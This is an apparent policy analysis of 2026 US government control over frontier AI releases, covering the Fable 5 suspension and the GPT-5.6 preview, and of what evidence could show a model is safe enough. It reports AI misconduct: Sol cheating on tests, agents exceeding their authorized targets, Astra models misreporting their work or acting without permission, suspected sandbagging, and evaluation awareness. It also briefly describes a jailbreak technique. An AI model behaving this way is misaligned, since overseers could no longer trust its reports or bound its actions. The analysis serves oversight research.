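Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. Lawyers at WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, found no penalties for companies that stay out, but warned that those companies might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.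 *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative site NewsBusters, quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that the order "expressly forbids" new licensing and so could not turn into an "FDA for AI".

Sacks overstates the president's denial of licensing power, which covers only one section of the order. A later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and another bars anyone from enforcing the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls against an AI company, and the company could not sue based on that denial.

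The 60 days ran out on 1 August. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, the administration reportedly finished the framework early that month and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. Because the benchmarks are classified and the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell where the threshold lies or how officials choose partners. By August, though, two releases had already shown how officials would act when worried about a model.

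### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its deployment. The government has not confirmed this approval, and no procedure for giving one existed at the time.

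Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws.

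Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Senior officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the models voluntarily. He refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter that required a license before any foreign national could use either model and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

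Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models to assess how dangerous the jailbreak was. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and the Cato Institute points out that officials offered verbal evidence with no report of an expert evaluation. On this evidence, the Amazon technique got past a safeguard but did not unlock the abilities that had made the model worrying. The government could still reasonably fear that more bypasses would follow, since this one was known within three days of launch.

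#### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, with which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. Using one on an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter:

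- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Export regulations allow Commerce to require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

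The main difficulty is that a user abroad receives only Fable 5's answers, while its weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have proposed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they think BIS lacks that power now.

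Commerce might reply that access can amount to handing over the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Someone with enough patience can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) took a more favorable view in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finding the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

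The letter's scope is harder to defend than its purpose. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give factual grounds for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But a rule about military intelligence in a few countries is an odd basis for banning every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

The order also affected uninvolved companies. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology firm with developers in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

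#### How Anthropic got its models back

Nobody had told Anthropic in advance what evidence would end the suspension. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The members asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access, who would decide, whether Commerce had measured other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had followed the notice process in the 2018 act.

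White House officials initially told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. Lau and colleagues recount that the government settled for much less after two weeks of negotiation. On 26 June, Commerce let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. The more dangerous version returned first because officials trusted its users. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

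By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is describing CAISI's view fairly, the old safeguards were already good, and it is hard to see what the government gained from an 18-day suspension that it could not have gained by asking for the new classifier.

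Lutnick's letter of 30 June records Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane observes that the letter sets no criteria for restoring the requirement and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

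### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day partners regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI launched a family of three models called GPT-5.6. It had planned to release them to everyone. Before the launch, it showed the government its plans and what the models could do, and the government asked it to start with a small group. OpenAI agreed and promised general availability "in the coming weeks".

Accounts differ slightly on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from informing the government as a courtesy to asking its permission. Lau and colleagues describe the partners as companies and organizations that the White House had vetted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the preview "bad news" when he announced it on social media. In a leaked memo, he told staff that this was not the company's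 preferred way to launch a model and that he hoped to work out something more sustainable with the government.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. The wait had lasted 12 days. OpenAI had said it would keep testing during the preview, but neither side publicly explained what officials had learned between 26 June and 8 July.

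The government could not use the process in the June order for either company because the agencies were still designing it. OpenAI had to rely on the order's general idea of trusted partners, a request from the White House, and the recent experience of its main competitor.

### From the September accord to December

In September Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI regulation with the heads of six companies: Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Its main measures include internal and external safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". External auditors could produce the kind of evidence that an approval law would need, but companies can legally release a model regardless of what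 the auditors find.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they plan to oversee, among other things, how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Several bills would replace the current practice with rules, but as of early December lawmakers had not agreed on the main provisions of any of them.

### Is this licensing?

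Two think tanks with very different politics have concluded that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. The Center for American Progress argues that several steps, none sufficient alone, have together created a licensing system in which officials set the standard, choose the early users and decide when the public gets access. The Cato Institute calls it a "licensing system in disguise". Cato also opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but considers the present arrangement worse in some respects because an agency acting under a statute has to give reasons and face challenges.

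The table compares the two cases with what a drug company meets under the 1962 amendments.

| Feature | Drug approval | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before sale | For every new drug | None; officials acted three days after launch | 12 days before broad launch |
| Who decided | The FDA | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| Published standard | Six statutory grounds for refusal | None | None |
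| Time limit | 180 days, unless both sides agree to more | None | None |
| Reasons | A refusal must rest on one of the six grounds | Legal grounds in a private letter that leaked; no technical findings | None published |
| Way to contest | A hearing, then a federal court of appeals | Negotiation, or a lawsuit | Negotiation |

The best evidence for the charge is the sequence of events. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its models voluntarily, Amodei refused, and a binding order with criminal penalties followed. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a request that it plainly disliked. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind. OpenAI has not said so, but it very likely did.

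Administration officials have also encouraged this reading. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the route in the June order, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote when he announced the end of the Fable 5 controls that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Approving a model goes beyond advising on it.

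Still, parts of the charge go too far. A licensing system requires every company to apply before it can sell. No federal rule requires an AI developer to file anything with BIS or the White House before a launch, so a company that hears nothing from officials can go ahead. Cato also says the Fable 5 case shows that companies will face retaliation if they refuse the supposedly voluntary tests, but Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for weeks. The tests gave it no protection when officials changed their minds. For companies, this is worse than licensing, because a license gives them something to rely on.

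The closest parallel in drug law to Anthropic's suspension is the emergency power to suspend sales of a hazardous drug and hold the hearing afterwards, though Anthropic did not get a hearing. The GPT-5.6 preview has no close parallel in the 1962 law, because the FDA does not need to ask a company to wait.

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how much control officials can exert over a launch, but it wrongly suggests that a developer knows what it would have to prove. Dean Ball, who was the primary author of the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to take a job at OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on one. It is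 drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. With such a scale, the two sides could at least have argued about the same question in June.

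The administration rejects the comparison with licensing. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a voluntary partnership and says that the government is not picking winners and losers. Kessler testified that the letter on Fable 5 rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy. He said that is-informed letters, unlike license applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. He also said that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security, but he expected the government to write more rules for frontier releases.

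Officials have a reasonable case for acting quickly when they learn that a model's safeguards may have failed, since they cannot spend months consulting the public first. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But urgency becomes a weaker justification the longer a suspension lasts, and after 18 days the government had still not published any technical reasons.

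The lack of reasons matters more because Anthropic and the government had already clashed. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Nothing on the public record shows that this dispute led to the June directive. If Commerce had measured Fable 5 and its competitors against the same published standard, outsiders would have had a way to check whether it did.

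## What would count as evidence that a model is safe enough?

Testing cannot meet the "proven safe" standard that Kevin Hassett described in May 2026, because people can give a general-purpose model an unlimited number of requests and testers can try only some of them.

By a statistical rule of thumb, a model that behaves well in all of $n$ independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. A thousand clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million such tasks a day. This estimate assumes that the trials resemble real use, but attackers look for requests that nobody has tried. Six days after launching Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

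The FDA judges whether a drug is safe for the uses on its label, not whether it is harmless, so it can approve a toxic cancer drug that would be too dangerous to approve as a sleeping pill. AI companies' own safety policies also allow some risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies are meant to keep risk at "an acceptable level".

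### A claim that a test could refute

To be testable, a claim that a model is safe enough needs four parts:

- A named harm, such as helping someone make a dangerous pathogen or break into a hospital's computers.
- A class of users, such as 50 vetted companies or anyone with a credit card.
- A set of safeguards, in the version that the developer will actually run.
- A tolerated level of risk, preferably as a number.

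A developer might claim, for example, that public access to its model, with the launch safeguards on, will raise the share of untrained people who can complete a certain laboratory procedure by no more than two percentage points. An experiment could disprove this. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and states that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". It names the harms and the safeguards but gives no level of risk, so it is hard to think of a test result that would contradict the claim.

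For harms that a user intends, a simple expression helps to sort the evidence:

$$\text{extra successful attacks} = A \times b \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

$A$ is the number of people who try to misuse the model, $b$ is the share who get past its safeguards, $p_1$ is their chance of success with the model's help, and $p_0$ is their chance without it. Checks on users reduce $A$. Adversarial tests estimate $b$, and uplift trials estimate $p_1 - p_0$. The expression is only a rough guide, because people who can defeat the safeguards are probably also better than average at the rest of the attack. It also leaves out harm the model causes without anyone asking for it, which needs a separate claim. How much risk to tolerate depends partly on how much good the model does, which requires a different kind of evidence.

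### Capability tests

A capability test measures whether a model can do a task, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. Low scores on well-designed tests are the simplest safety evidence, since a model that can't help with an attack doesn't need safeguards to stop it from helping. But a low score may only mean that the testers gave the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, which researchers call under-elicitation. Scores can also be too high, for example if the model saw the answers in training.

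A measurement that METR (2026) attempted in June shows how much can depend on the scoring. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had run in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

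| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three ways of scoring attempts in which a model cheats have problems. Counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although for a claim about hacking, finding bugs in a test environment is arguably the skill in question. When METR discarded the attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval was more than five years of full-time work.

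METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. If a law had set a threshold of 40 hours, Sol's point estimate would have fallen below it under one scoring rule and above it under the other two. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify the scoring rule, including how to treat cheating, before the test.

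### Adversarial tests of safeguards

In an adversarial test, often called red-teaming, people or programs try to jailbreak the model. Developers tend to report the share of attacks that fail, but that rate alone is weak evidence of how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate is 91.5 percent. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of succeeding, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.915^{10}$, or about 59 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a technique that works will reuse it, and OpenAI can close the account of someone who keeps trying.

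It is more useful to know how much effort an attack takes. Anthropic, for example, reported that thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak, though a reader would also want to know how skilled the attackers were. The narrow jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found soon after launch is consistent with that report, but it shows that a large testing effort can miss a method that other people find quickly.

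OpenAI also re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra and attacked it with automated systems. Re-running old attacks shows whether the developer has fixed known problems, but those problems can return in a later model, so test results for one version are weak evidence about the next. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse, but thezvi thinks this only partly fixed the problem.

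### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without a model's help. It is the closest thing in AI safety to a drug trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial on laboratory biology.

They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The main outcome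 was completing three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. (The virus was a common laboratory tool and not a pathogen.)

Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people (6.6 percent) with only the internet. The risk ratio, the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So the models may have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without them.

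#### How large the trial would have to be

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than anyone had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, and for a difference that large, 75 people per group is enough. With rates near 5 percent it is far too few. The usual formula for the number of people per group is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

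where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two success rates. $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.96 for the conventional two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.842 for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, $\bar{p}$ is 0.075 and the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.3725 + 0.842 \times 0.3708)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 435$$

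The number grows very quickly as the effect gets smaller:

| Rise in the success rate | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 20% | 76 |
| From 5% to 10% | 435 |
| From 5% to 7.5% | About 1,470 |
| From 5% to 6% | About 8,160 |

The actual trial was therefore the right size to detect a quadrupling. It had only about a one in five chance of detecting a doubling from 5 to 10 percent, or one in three with the more lenient one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used. Starting from the 6.6 percent they observed, they calculated 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds. The result can't exclude a doubling, so it doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

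Other results in the study suggest that the models helped a little. Of the participants with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose to pool the data from all five tasks, and they estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. A modest benefit is therefore most likely, and a benefit much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely for these novices and these models.

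The benefit could be larger today. The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

#### Who benefits from a small trial

A law that accepted "no significant difference" as proof of safety would reward weak studies. An AI developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability wants its trial to show no effect, and the easiest way to get that result is to run a small trial. A drug company, by contrast, has a reason to recruit enough patients because it wants to detect an effect.

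The solution is for the regulator to state in advance the largest rise it will tolerate, and for the developer to show that the upper end of the confidence interval falls below that limit. Drug researchers use a similar method, called a non-inferiority trial, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. To rule out a rise of five percentage points from a base of 5 percent, a developer would need about 300 people per group if the model truly made no difference, and more if it helped slightly. A limit of one percentage point would require roughly 7,500 people per group. For a harm as severe as a pandemic, even a one-point rise might be too much to tolerate, so no practical trial could show on its own that the model is safe enough.

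### Tests of the model's own conduct

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Conduct tests put it in a realistic situation, often one that gives it an incentive to break a rule, and record what it does. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

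UK AISI got the opposite ranking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in the institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. Both results may be correct, since the scenarios differed. But if a regulator had seen only one of the tests, its view of which model was safer would have depended on whether the test was OpenAI's or UK AISI's. Developers also learn from past incidents when they train the next model, so that model may behave more safely in a test based on a known incident than in an unfamiliar situation.

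#### Models that can recognize a test

In a drug trial, doctors and patients often don't know who is getting the real drug, because knowing could change how they behave. An AI model may also behave differently if it can distinguish a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. It might behave well only because it recognizes the test, or misbehave because it infers that a simulated action has no consequences, so the test could make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. It might also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

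*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

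Li and colleagues also summarize the main findings of 2025. Needham and colleagues measured scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic found that spoken awareness of tests rose from 20 to 80 percent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

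These studies mostly show that models can recognize tests when asked. It is harder to establish whether models consider the question unprompted and act on the answer, and *EvalDetectBench* doesn't try to measure this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that some ways of thinking about a test affect a model's behavior differently from others, so suppressing all such thoughts is not a reliable goal.

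The measurements are also easily skewed. Li and colleagues found that 11 percent of the variation in their scores for real conversations came from which model had written the conversation, enough to change the ranking of the models tested. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, which is another example of under-elicitation.

The worst case for a pre-market rule is a model that hides its faults well enough to pass. Transformer quotes an OpenAI monitoring researcher who was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety work it disliked. This is unconfirmed, but OpenAI's tests could not easily have ruled it out, because Astra could underperform undetected when researchers told it to. METR makes a similar point about Sol's cheating. It took some comfort from the fact that the faults were obvious and OpenAI reported them. It would worry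 more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot resolve this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Tests can also miss faults even when a model isn't hiding them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods revealed failures that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring access. This is an early example of evidence from limited release. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior.

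### A release that tests stopped

Despite these weaknesses, conduct tests have stopped a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's account, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

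This decision is stronger evidence of good faith than a favorable test result, because OpenAI gave up a product that was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work. The timing may have made the decision easier, since OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before and AI executives were due to meet the president the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company had also put its largest planned training run on hold in August to collect "more evidence of alignment".

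The decision doesn't show how safe a model must be for release. Jain described a trade-off between a model that always stops to ask, which is lazy, and one that never gives up, which may exceed its authority. OpenAI chose a point between them, but neither its statement nor the press reports gave a number. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on later models.

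One of those, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In the passages of the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Omitting obstacles sounds like a milder, perhaps much milder, form of the dishonesty that had counted against GPT-6.1. But without published thresholds, an outsider can't tell whether the model improved enough to meet the same standard or OpenAI lowered the standard.

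### Safety cases

Every test so far covers only part of the claim that a model is safe enough, so somebody has to combine the results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries.

A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can check. For a model with strong hacking skills, the main claim might be that public release will not lead to more than a stated number of serious break-ins a year. One supporting claim, backed by adversarial tests, would be that the safeguards stop nearly all harmful requests. Another would be that monitoring catches the remaining attackers before they do much damage. A third, backed by conduct tests, would be that the model doesn't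 attack anyone on its own initiative. The safety case also lists its assumptions, such as how many people will try to misuse the model, and what would make the argument invalid after release.

This format makes gaps easier to see, but a well-organized argument can still be wrong. Its author is usually the developer, who wants it to succeed. It may omit a harm that nobody thought of, and the safeguards it relies on may fail together. Suppose a classifier misses 10 percent of attacks and account monitoring also misses 10 percent. If the misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of attacks get past both. If both miss the same attacks, the figure is 10 percent. Evidence can fail together too. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize tests, could undermine both the capability and the conduct evidence. A reviewer should therefore look hardest at the places where the author has multiplied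 small probabilities.

### Comparison with a controlled drug trial

A good drug trial measures an outcome in patients, such as survival, or a substitute, such as blood pressure, that researchers have checked against real outcomes. AI researchers can't ethically test whether a model helps people start an epidemic, so they use substitutes like the three laboratory tasks. They have no safe way to check how well success at a substitute predicts success at starting an epidemic, so experts have to judge this even when the trial is well run.

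Replication is harder too. A drug keeps the same formula for decades, so a second team can repeat a trial years later. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two trials for a new drug. Hong and colleagues ran one trial at one site, and by the time they published it in February 2026, six months after the last session, developers had released newer models. Repeating it with GPT-6 Astra would be a new experiment rather than a replication, because both the model and its safeguards would be different. Quick automated tests are easier to repeat for each version, which is a strong practical reason to use them even though they measure the real harm less directly.

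Drug companies usually pay for their own trials, so independence in drug law depends mostly on the FDA's power to see the data and inspect the people who collected it. Hong and colleagues did well by this standard. They registered their plan before the trial began, had an outside statistician assign the groups, and did not tell the people judging the results who had used models. They lowered the success threshold for producing the virus after the study ended, but before they learned which group was which. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which was consulted on the design but had no authority over it. METR had less freedom in evaluating Sol, because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information,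 and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

AI testing differs most from drug testing in its lack of agreed thresholds. Drug researchers share conventions on statistical significance, and each trial tests a claim that the company has fixed in advance. For AI, METR counts twelve company safety policies, all written by the developers themselves. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful. Before ordering a trial with 435 people per group, a regulator would have to decide that a doubling from 5 to 10 percent was the effect it needed to detect.

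## What would effective mean for a general-purpose model?

Under the 1962 drug law, a drug is effective if it does what its label claims, for a stated condition at a stated dose. A general-purpose model has no single claim, condition or dose. The same model can draft a lease, debug a payroll system and comment on a rash, and its developer can't list everything people will ask it to do.

Most uses of a model therefore resemble off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a purpose that isn't on its label. American doctors may do this, though the drug company generally may not promote the drug for that purpose. Off-label prescribing still involves a trained doctor, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually has no such intermediary. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act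 treated general chatbots as a typical example of limited risk, and that therapy then turned out to be one of their main unexpected uses.

Medical regulators already have this problem. A 2025 report in the Journal of the American Medical Association, quoted by Tobey and colleagues, warned that generative tools can do so many tasks that they "seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework for device regulation". Intended use is the purpose a seller offers a product for, and it largely determines what the FDA reviews. Some companies are probably using this to avoid the FDA by describing their bots as wellness products rather than therapy.

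A legislature could still give "effective" a meaning for AI models, or it could drop the word:

| Meaning | Evidence that would meet it | Who could produce it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model performs as advertised | Controlled tests of each advertised use | The developer, with outside evaluators repeating the tests | Every use that the developer doesn't advertise |
| Early access brings the chosen users its promised benefit | Results among those users, compared with similar users without access | The users, with the developer | The wider public, and harm to outsiders |
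| The safeguards work | Attacks on the safeguards, and counts of legitimate requests blocked | The developer, government testers and private firms | Whether the model is any use |
| No efficacy test; the law regulates harm alone | Evidence that harm stays below a limit | The same testers | Any weighing of benefit against risk |

### Holding developers to their advertising

The rule closest to the drug law would require a model to perform as advertised. If a developer claimed its model helps accountants close their books faster, it would have to run a trial in which some accountants use the model and others don't. Such trials would be fairly cheap for tasks with a checkable answer, like fixing a software bug.

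The developer chooses what to advertise. A drug company has to name a use to get its drug approved, but an AI developer could call its product "a helpful assistant," which is too vague to test. The law could require developers to list specific uses and run a trial for each, but people would still use the model for purposes the trials didn't cover.

The tests might also measure the wrong thing. CAISI has acknowledged that many AI evaluations don't include a precise statement of what they measured or whether the measurement is valid. FDA clearance doesn't always require evidence that patients do better. Tobey and colleagues describe a study of roughly 1,000 FDA-cleared medical devices containing AI. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had not gone through clinical testing, and many of the recalls came within a year of clearance. These findings are only suggestive without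 the testing rate among devices that stayed on sale.

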